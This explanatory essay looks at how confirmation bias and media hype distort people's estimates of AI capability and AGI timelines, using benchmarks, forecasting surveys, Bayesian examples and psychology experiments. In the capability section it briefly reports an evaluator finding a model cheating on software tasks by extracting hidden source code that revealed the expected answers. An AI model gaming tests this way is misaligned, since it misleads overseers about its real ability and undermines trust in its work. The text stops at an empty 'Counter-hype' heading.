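# How confirmation bias and media hype distort personal estimates of AI capability and timelines

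## What capability and timeline estimates are

Artificial intelligence (AI) has changed so quickly that most people now have some opinion about what it can do and when it will do more. They form these opinions from news reports, other people's forecasts and their own trials of a chatbot, then use them to choose a course of study, an investment or a vote. Some errors come from a person's own confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Others come from outside, through hype, which consists of public claims that are stronger or more prominent than the evidence justifies, and counter-hype, which is the same fault in claims that AI has failed or stalled. These errors can lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI progress.

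A capability estimate is a belief about how often an AI system succeeds at a stated kind of task under stated conditions. A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. Calling either estimate distorted requires knowing exactly what it is and what would make it right.

### Capability estimates

The question "Can AI do accounting?" has no answer until someone specifies which system, which tasks, how often it has to succeed, what counts as success and how much effort it may use. Changing any one of these can change the answer from yes to no.

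A capability estimate depends on the whole system tested, including the software that runs the model. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning tests for AI, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the model has to work out the goal for itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A reader could therefore honestly report either that more than a third of the test remains unsolved or that almost none of it does.

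Capability estimates also depend on the choice of task. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Yet two of the six lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Even the word "succeeds" needs a definition. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR found that the model's measured ability depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. Someone who cares only whether the model can produce a passing file might count a run with cheating as a success, but an employer probably would not.

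Effort covers money, time, number of attempts and human help. METR runs each model up to a limit on time and on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), then checks whether the budget was large enough, because a model can fail by running out of budget rather than by lacking the ability. Somebody who types one sentence into a free chatbot and dislikes the reply learns only about that chatbot at that level of effort.

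A usable capability estimate therefore has to be specific: "This model, in this coding tool, with one attempt and no human help, fixes bugs that take an experienced programmer an hour, and the fix passes the project's tests about 80% of the time." Somebody could check that claim and find it false, whereas "AI can code" is so vague that it is much harder to disprove and tells a listener much less.

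### Benchmarks and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Its great strength is that the test conditions are written down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Saturation means that the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them or show further progress. The review also describes contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores.

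A percentage score also leaves open how hard the tasks were. METR's answer is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write such a curve is

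p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose that h is eight hours and b is 1. The chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks of two hours or less, and 90% for tasks of about 53 minutes or less. "Eight hours" and "two hours" can both be true of one model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% figure to anyone deciding how much work to hand over without review.

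A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

People misread the measure in other ways. It refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works by itself, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times assume a newcomer, such as a freelancer, who lacks the background knowledge of an established employee. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. It expects horizons across all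 economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Since May 2026 METR has also warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing set of tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), draws on longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an open-ended task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A single number for "AI ability" would hide either this result or the rapid gains in coding.

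### Timeline estimates

A timeline estimate is easiest to picture as a curve showing the probability that a milestone will have arrived by each future date. The curve never falls, but it may flatten out below 100% if the forecaster thinks the milestone might never come. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%. The tails are the early and late dates when the forecaster thinks arrival is possible but less likely.

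Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a long-running question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, reports that as of February 2026 the forecasters gave, on average, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A headline that shortened this to "AGI expected in 2033" would leave out both the 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2029 and the 50% chance that it arrives after 2033 or never. Someone starting a long training course would want to know about both possibilities.

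The curve also shifts as time passes. Suppose 2029 goes by without AGI and the forecasters learn nothing else. They must remove the 25% probability they had assigned to the period before that date and scale up the rest to total 100%. The chance of AGI by 2033 is then 25 out of 75, or one in three, so the median moves later than 2033 even though nobody made a mistake. Nor would the arrival of AGI in 2028 refute a median of 2033, since the original curve gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029.

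### How the milestone moves the date

Public forecasts of AGI often use the term to mean different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Under Legg's proposed test, a system must pass a broad suite of ordinary human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. Legg reserves "full AGI" for systems that cover the entire range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories, and placed it three to six years after minimal AGI.

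Demis Hassabis, another founder of the same laboratory, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis suggests testing for this by training a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His estimate also comes without a probability, so a listener cannot tell whether he is nearly sure or is naming the most likely window.

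An expert panel gave a median estimate of 2050, assuming the milestone is reached before 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines the milestone as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, so a system could meet Legg's definition and fail this one solely because it is too expensive.

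At the other extreme, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Without one, nobody can place the claim on a curve.

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters are predicting different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widespread products use it; and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The review also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues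 attribute this 69-year gap partly to the extra time that economic deployment takes, but they also list it among the effects of question wording, so part of it may come from how respondents reacted to the phrasing.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement, though. Hassabis's milestone is hard to reach, yet his date falls about two decades before the panel's median. Even if minimal AGI arrived in 2027, Legg's gap of three to six years would put full AGI after Hassabis's window in most cases. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data, even when they use the same definition.

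### Bias, noise and calibration

Estimates go wrong by leaning or by scattering. Bias is error that leans in one direction. Noise is scatter, error that falls now on one side of the truth and now on the other. Suppose a model really succeeds at 60% of some kind of task. Three friends guess 78%, 80% and 82%. They agree closely, and on average they are 20 points too high, which is bias. Three strangers guess 40%, 60% and 80%. Their average is exactly right, although two of them individually miss by 20 points, which is noise. Statisticians combine the two in one equation:

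mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance here measures the scatter of the guesses around their own average. For the friends the sum is 400 plus about 3, and for the strangers it is 0 plus about 267. Averaging the guesses removes the strangers' error but almost none of the friends'. Noise is also easier to notice than bias, because disagreement is visible before anyone knows the truth, while a shared bias can look like consensus.

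METR's measurements contain both noise and bias. Metavert lists a 50% time horizon of about 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, and the width of that interval reflects noise. In March 2026, METR (2026) discussed a mistake in its statistical model that had biased its results upward. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the mistake had also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

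A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so if 2028 passes without minimal AGI, that alone will not show that Legg's 50% was badly calibrated. Forecasters can use scoring rules to grade a whole record of predictions, but no such record exists for AGI, as Sarma and colleagues stress. A good record on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

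### Bayes' rule and a starting point

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

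Suppose a shop owner thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model can keep the shop's books to an acceptable standard, which means prior odds of 1 to 4. The owner tries the model on one month's receipts and gets a good result. If a capable model has a 60% chance of a good result and an incapable one has a 30% chance, the likelihood ratio is 2. The posterior odds are 2 to 4, or 1 to 2, so the probability rises from 20% to about 33%. Anyone prepared to raise an estimate after a success must also be prepared to lower it after a failure. If the result had been bad, the likelihood ratio would have been 40% divided by 70%, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 7, a probability of 12.5%.

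The rule needs a starting point, which in this field quickly goes out of date. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that often finish well-specified software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. They are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement, such as choosing a research direction. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than an earlier Claude model on tasks with checkable results. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but said this conclusion was uncertain.

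## Confirmation bias and how it differs from rational doubt

Bayes' rule gives sound results only if a reader judges each piece of evidence by the same standard, whichever side it favours. Confirmation bias can break that condition in three ways. Biased search means looking mainly where supporting evidence is likely to turn up, as when someone who thinks AI has stalled follows only commentators who agree. Biased interpretation means reading evidence as more favourable to one's view than it is. Biased recall means remembering supporting evidence better than opposing evidence. Someone convinced that AI will soon do most office work can make the same mistakes in the other direction.

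Psychologists have tested all of these, with mixed results. The claim that people judge unwelcome evidence harshly has held up much better than the best-known claim about confirmation bias, that mixed evidence drives opposing camps further apart.

### Searching for evidence

The classic experiment on how people search for evidence used a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and after each set Wason told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

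Wason's rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as "numbers going up by two". A student with that idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, hear "yes" each time and announce the wrong rule. Six students were right at their first announcement, twenty-two were wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while those who began with a wrong rule tried fewer than four. The successful students also tried far more sets that conflicted with their ideas. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, just over half of the next sets they tried still fitted it.

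*First Impressions Matter*, by the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999), describes a reply to this kind of result from the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha. In 1987 they argued that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias could be a "positive test strategy", their name for testing cases that should come out positive if one's hypothesis is true. They also argued that this strategy is often sensible. It is a good way to catch a hypothesis that is too broad. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who believed in "going up by two" and tried 1, 3, 5 would have heard "no". The strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because the real rule is broader than almost any guess that 2, 4, 6 suggests, so every set that fits the guess also fits the rule.

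That defence applies to the choice of test but not to the confidence people draw from it. When a "yes" is certain whether or not the guess is right, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's confidence in the guess. Rabin and Schrag think people overestimate how much they learn from such answers. People who try a chatbot only on prompts they expect it to pass risk making the same mistake.

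Later work also suggests that people can look for counterexamples when the task is simpler. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) reports that undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but changed strategy when they also had to invent them.

Outside puzzle experiments, researchers usually study how people search for information by offering them a list of articles and recording which ones they open. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Herd, 2026) reviews this literature and cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, which found an odds ratio of 1.92. This means that people picked nearly two items that agreed with their views for every one that didn't.

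### Interpreting and remembering it

In the founding study of biased interpretation, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) picked 48 students with firm views on the death penalty from a survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates. Half supported it and half opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, they first saw a card with the result, then read about the method and its critics, rated the study, and said how far it had changed their minds.

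Each camp thought the study favouring its own side was better done, and students said their views had become more extreme. The studies' details seem to have mattered. After seeing only the results, both camps reported moving in the direction of each finding. But after reading the methods and criticisms, opponents said the study favouring deterrence had left them more opposed to the death penalty than before.

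Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got much the same answers.

| Measure | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of pro-deterrence study minus rating of the other, 1979 | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| The same, replication | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty, 1979 | +1.5 | −1.7 |
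| The same, replication | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Yet Guess and Coppock reject the usual conclusion. One problem is that Lord and colleagues asked people how their attitudes had changed instead of measuring them before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that took both measurements has found polarization. Psychologists had raised doubts much earlier. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, but the polarization they observed was in the attitude changes people reported. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that genuine polarization after mixed evidence occurs but is infrequent.

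The other problem is that everyone in the 1979 study read the same mixture of reports, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned nearly 700 people to different pairs of reports. People who read two reports in favour of deterrence ended about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than those who read two against, among supporters and opponents alike. Two further experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, showed a similar pattern. Across all three, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information.

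Unwelcome reports changed people's beliefs more than welcome ones did. Guess and Coppock estimate that each report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by 0.36 points, while each report in favour raised it by 0.12. Among opponents, each report in favour raised belief by 0.31 points, while each one against lowered it by 0.20. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because people who start near the end of a scale have little room to move further towards it. But there is no sign in these figures that people ignored the reports they disliked.

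So a person can call a study shoddy and still move towards its conclusion. But the averages could hide a few people who moved the opposite way, and Guess and Coppock suspect that a hostile political argument might have effects that a dry summary of research does not. Their participants also could not avoid the reports, whereas biased search lets people avoid evidence they dislike.

Rabin and Schrag describe an experiment in which the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same material on the Three Mile Island accident and a false military alert. Of the supporters, 54% became more favourable and 7% less favourable, while 45% of the opponents became more hostile and 7% less hostile. People can take an accident with limited damage as evidence that the safeguards work or that disaster is close, and they can interpret an AI system's misbehaviour in a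 test in the same two ways. However, everyone in the experiment read the same material, so the result has the weakness that Guess and Coppock identified in the capital punishment study.

Herd describes a 2006 experiment by Taber and Lodge in which people with strong beliefs and good knowledge of politics spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. They used most of the extra time to find fault, and their knowledge gave them more objections to raise.

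The evidence for bias in memory is weaker. Herd found some studies in which people remembered arguments they agreed with about 10% better than opposing ones, others that found no difference, and a few in which people remembered opposing arguments better. He suspects that people tend to remember the opposing arguments that irritate them most, which may not be the best ones. A sceptic who mainly remembers AI optimists' silliest predictions would have a poor understanding of the case for optimism, even if they remembered those predictions very well.

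### Motivated reasoning, anchoring and availability

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by what a person wants to be true. It usually favors the same conclusions as confirmation bias, because people tend to like their own beliefs, but the two differ when a belief is unwelcome. For example, an illustrator might expect AI to take over most commissions within two years, and dread it. If the illustrator read an ambiguous report about image generators, confirmation bias would lead them to see it as more evidence for their forecast, while motivated reasoning would lead them to find it reassuring.

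Herd describes a 2002 experiment on the effect of motive, in which Dawson and colleagues asked people to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 15% searched properly for a counterexample in the ordinary case, compared with about 50% when the rule implied something they would hate to be true, such as that they might die early. Evidently, many people could find the right test when they wanted the rule to fail. Herd lists motives that favour different sides in debates about AI: hope for a bright future, loyalty to a group or theory, and pride in being farsighted or willing to face doom.

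Anchoring is the excessive influence of a starting point on an estimate. Someone who hears "2030" before estimating when AGI will arrive may stay too close to that date, even with no prior opinion to defend. Rabin and Schrag use the word for a related failing, in which people form a view and then stop attending to new information. They cite an experiment by Bruner and Potter, who showed about 90 people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with a very blurred picture eventually identified it, compared with more than half of those who began with a slightly blurred one, although every picture ended equally sharp. Rabin and Schrag point out that ignoring new information can be reasonable when attending to it takes effort, but misreading it as support for an existing view cannot.

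Anchoring and misreading can be hard to tell apart in practice. Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021), in *First Impression Bias*, found that stock analysts issued optimistic earnings forecasts for a firm if it had done especially well in the year before they began to follow it, and pessimistic forecasts if it had done badly. Either anchoring or misreading could produce that pattern, which appeared even though analysts make forecasts for a living. Someone who first tried a chatbot in a bad year for chatbots could easily carry that impression forward in the same way.

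Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A widely shared chatbot mistake makes failures feel frequent to both believers and sceptics. The effect of availability depends on which events are memorable, so it can push people away from what they already believe.

### How misreading builds up

Rabin and Schrag modeled a person who applies Bayes' rule correctly but sometimes misreads the evidence. The person starts out thinking two hypotheses equally likely, then receives signals one at a time. Each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability θ (theta), which is more than one half. Once the person leans toward one hypothesis, they unknowingly misread each signal against it as support with probability q.

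Suppose θ is 0.75 and q is 0.5, and the person has come to lean towards the wrong hypothesis. A quarter of the signals really do support it. The other three quarters contradict it, but the person misreads half of those, so the share that appears to support the mistake is

(1 − θ) + qθ = 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625

More than half of the news now seems to confirm the error, so further reading tends to strengthen it. Somebody who starts out undecided, with the same θ and q, has about a 13% chance of ending up practically certain of the wrong hypothesis, however many signals arrive. Without misreading, the chance is zero. With misreading and weaker evidence (θ = 0.6), it is 34%. With θ back at 0.75, a person who starts out 75% sure of the wrong hypothesis has a 48% chance of never escaping it.

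The trap exists only when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which is one third when signals are right three-quarters of the time. If the bias is milder, enough evidence eventually corrects the mistake. In the model, biased people still pick the more likely hypothesis on average, but they are too sure of it.

People who have only recently changed their minds are an exception. They are likely to be underconfident, because they spent a long time misreading the evidence for the view they now hold. If that evidence persuaded them anyway, it was probably stronger than it looked to them.

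The model is deliberately crude. In it, for example, the chance of misreading evidence does not grow with conviction, though Rabin and Schrag think it might in real life. They argue that the results would be similar if people merely overlooked contrary evidence. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues tested their own learning model in an experiment on financial advice, and their results support the idea that people use unclear signals to reinforce their current beliefs.

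A little bias is enough to drive people's estimates apart. Suppose two readers are estimating the probability that AI will be able to run a small firm's accounts unaided by 2030. One starts at 80% (odds of 4) and the other at 20% (odds of 1/4). They then see ten reports, alternately for and against. Each favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each unfavourable one has a ratio of 1/2. Unbiased readers would end where they began, because the reports cancel out.

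Now suppose that each reader gives half weight to uncongenial reports on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. For the optimist, an unfavourable report now has a ratio of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. After all ten reports the optimist's odds are

4 × 2⁵ × (1/2)^2.5 ≈ 22.6

which is a probability of about 96%. The pessimist ends at about 4%. Ten more reports of the same kind would take them to about 99% and 1%.

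No single report in this example causes a backlash. One unfavourable report moves the optimist from 80% to about 74%, which is in the right direction but not far enough. An experiment could therefore find that everybody moves towards the evidence, as Guess and Coppock's did, and still miss a bias that matters over hundreds of articles. This is only a possibility, since their own estimates show no such discount.

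### When polarization is rational

People's beliefs can also diverge without any bias. A surprising claim is evidence about its source as well as about the world, so a reader who already has good grounds for a belief should trust a source somewhat less after it contradicts that belief.

Suppose one reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a certain model can translate contracts to a professional standard, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Both follow the same two outlets. They think each outlet is equally likely to be careful (right 90% of the time) or careless (right half the time). Outlet A reports that the model can do the work, and outlet B reports that it cannot. The reports cancel out, so the readers' estimates stay at 80% and 20%, but their trust in the outlets changes. The first reader now thinks there is a 55% chance that A is careful and a 26% chance that B is, and the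 second reader thinks the reverse.

A week later the outlets disagree about an unrelated question, on which both readers start at 50%. A says yes and B says no. Both readers apply Bayes' rule exactly to the same two reports. The first moves up to about 62% and the second moves down to about 38%, so they now disagree even though neither has made a mistake.

Guess and Coppock, citing Benoît and Dubra, note that Bayesian learning allows polarization, and even backlash, if people differ about how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Harsh ratings of an unwelcome study therefore do not prove bias. Someone who has seen a model fail at arithmetic fifty times is right to examine closely a report that it never fails.

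One sign that separates bias from reasonable doubt is counting the same belief twice. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher can sensibly interpret the answer in light of the pupil's earlier work, but it is a mistake to then treat the resulting mark as fresh evidence that the pupil is bright. Believers in AI make this mistake when they read a vague chatbot reply as insightful because they think the model is clever, then quote the reply as evidence that it is. Sceptics make it when they dismiss a benchmark result as probably contaminated, then add it to a list of contaminated benchmarks.

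Rational distrust also applies consistently to a source or method. The first reader in the example would discount outlet B's next report whether the news was good or bad, while a biased reader would trust B again as soon as it published something welcome. Herd describes a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto that tested something similar. People rated the methods of scientific studies, and those who knew that the results went against their politics gave much lower ratings than those who did not know the results. Celniker and Ditto also measured prior beliefs and found that preferences had a separate effect.

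The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that assign first impressions at random, because people who already disagree may differ in knowledge as well as opinion. Rabin and Schrag report an experiment by Darley and Gross in which 70 undergraduates judged the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. Students who had only seen her in a well-off neighbourhood placed her at grade 4.29 on average, and those who had only seen her in a poor one placed her at 3.90. Others in each group also watched a video of her answering questions with mixed success. Their averages were 4.67 and 3.71, so the video widened the gap from about 0.4 of a grade to nearly a full grade. If the two groups had agreed about how an able or a weak reader would answer, Bayes' rule would have moved their estimates in the same direction.

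People can also check for confirmation bias by looking at how they expect their own beliefs to change. Someone who reasons well and is 80% sure of a claim cannot expect to be surer next year, because the 80% should already include any expected increase. A sceptic who feels certain that next year's models will disappoint, whatever they can do, has decided how to interpret the evidence before it exists, as has an enthusiast who feels certain of being impressed.

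Surveys can rarely show whether people are biased or doubting rationally. Herd cites a proof by Little (2025) that, when researchers know only a proxy for people's motives, such as party membership, a perfectly Bayesian person with different starting beliefs could have given the same answers as a biased one. Polls showing AI optimists and pessimists moving further apart in their views would therefore not establish that either group was biased. Herd replies that defending people as rational in this way can require strong assumptions, including their confidence that their own starting beliefs and trusted friends are better than other people's.

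### Shifting milestones

Critics often accuse AI sceptics of redefining a milestone after a machine has reached it. Wason saw something similar in his number puzzle, where three students who were told their rule was wrong later announced the same rule in different words, apparently thinking it was new. One of them replaced "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones" with a rule that adds the difference between the first two numbers to the second to get the third, which yields the same sets. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people believe a failed spell would have worked if someone had pronounced it correctly.

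Some redefinition is justified, though. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it could only play chess. Anyone who had treated championship chess as proof of general intelligence learned that a machine could manage it without general intelligence. The milestone's likelihood ratio had always been lower than they thought, so lowering their estimate of it corrected a mistake.

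A sceptic who decides, after AI reaches a milestone, that it shows less than they had said is making an excuse unless they have evidence beyond the success itself and accept that they misjudged the milestone. Suppose a sceptic gave a 10% chance that AI would prove a famous open conjecture by 2026, and said that such a proof would show real reasoning. Models have since proved such conjectures. The sceptic may have good grounds, from studying how the proofs came about, for thinking that they show less than expected. The timeline estimate was still a bad miss, because it concerned only whether the event would happen. Having misjudged what one milestone would show, the sceptic should also be less sure about what the next one would show.

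Believers shift milestones too, usually by lowering them. Jensen Huang, for example, claimed that AGI had arrived but did not define AGI, so no failure of any current system could count against his claim. A forecaster whose predicted date has passed can decide that the milestone was "essentially" met.

### How much to correct for

In his essay, Herd tries to estimate how much confirmation bias distorts the beliefs of people who think about AI for a living. He argues that bias enters when people choose how to frame a question, when they select, evaluate and remember evidence, and when they rely on experts who have biases of their own. He gives each stage a multiplier and combines them. By his estimates, someone who carefully reads all sides but is attached to a favourite framing would be 69% confident in a claim when the evidence supports 50%. A typical person would be 86% confident, and someone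 in an echo chamber 97%.

These numbers deserve little weight, as Herd himself stresses. His multipliers for framing are guesses, and he assumes that social effects are about as large as individual ones. He also converts the 1.92 ratio for selecting articles almost directly into a multiplier on belief. But the effect of choosing six congenial articles and three uncongenial ones depends on how strong the articles are. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction, the three extra congenial ones multiply the odds by 8, but if each has a ratio of 1.1, they multiply the odds by only about 1.3. Guess and Coppock's experiments also show that lopsided ratings of evidence need not lead to lopsided changes in belief. Still, small biases can add up if they push the same way at several stages. This is likely to happen in AI forecasting, because forecasters get little or no feedback on the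 questions that matter most.

Herd concludes that nearly everyone is too confident about most things. He suggests stating probabilities as ranges, noticing when an argument is uncomfortable, and building the best case for the opposite view. One reader replied that this came dangerously close to telling everybody to be less confident, when people need better calibration and some need to be more confident. Herd answered that he thought few people did. Two other readers then said they had tested themselves and found they were underconfident, one on a short quiz and the other over several months of forecasting on Metaculus. Another commenter argued that someone who really understands every side's arguments, and can see the flaws, may be justified in holding a firm view while experts disagree. Herd agreed, and both thought this was rare.

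The objectors have the stronger argument on the general point, though two volunteers in a comment thread cannot show how common underconfidence is. Moving every estimate towards 50% would damage sound estimates as well as biased ones. A person who is 95% sure that next year's models will beat this year's at programming can rely on a long record of improvement, and would gain nothing by dropping to 70%. The advice would also backfire for Rabin and Schrag's recent converts. Someone who doubted AI progress for years and has just changed their mind has probably discounted much favourable evidence, and may need to move further in the new direction. The same applies to an enthusiast who has just become sceptical.

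## Hype and the selection of public claims

A reader who weighs every article fairly can still form a distorted estimate of AI capability or timelines, because the articles are an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. The evidence that reaches readers depends on who chooses to work on AI, who offers predictions, and what editors choose to print and put in headlines. Some of the published claims are also exaggerated.

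### Judging a claim by the evidence of its day

A claim is hype if it goes beyond the evidence available when it was made, even if it later comes true. For example, nobody in 2020 had grounds for certainty that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, so anyone who called it certain was hyping, and a proof by that date would not change this. Readers who judge claims only by their outcomes will learn to trust people whose exaggerations happened to come true.

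In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nusca (2025) describes what followed in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom's site lists a problem as "open" when he does not know of a paper that solves it. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

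The claim had grown stronger as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it from a modest first post to one by the mathematician Mark Sellke, who wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Sellke's phrase was accurate, but Weil's "previously unsolved" presented a literature search as a mathematical discovery.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved it every year and almost all of them are wrong, so a well-informed reader had reason to be wary. But Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer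 can check every step. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly and that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement.

Checks this strict can make a claim credible even if its prior probability was very low. Suppose only one claimed proof in 10,000 is right, a right proof always passes, and a wrong one passes once in a million times. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of a million, which raises the odds that the proof is right from about 1 to 10,000 to about 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Weil's post came with no comparable check.

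Even so, the evidence did not support every possible claim about the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks that found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers. Its second draft, dated 22 November, ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. By then it was a fact that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but it would have been hype to say that mathematicians understood why it is true.

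Anthropic had been careful about the same problem three months earlier, in August, when it announced that Claude had found a related result but had not managed to resolve the hypothesis itself.

### Counter-hype

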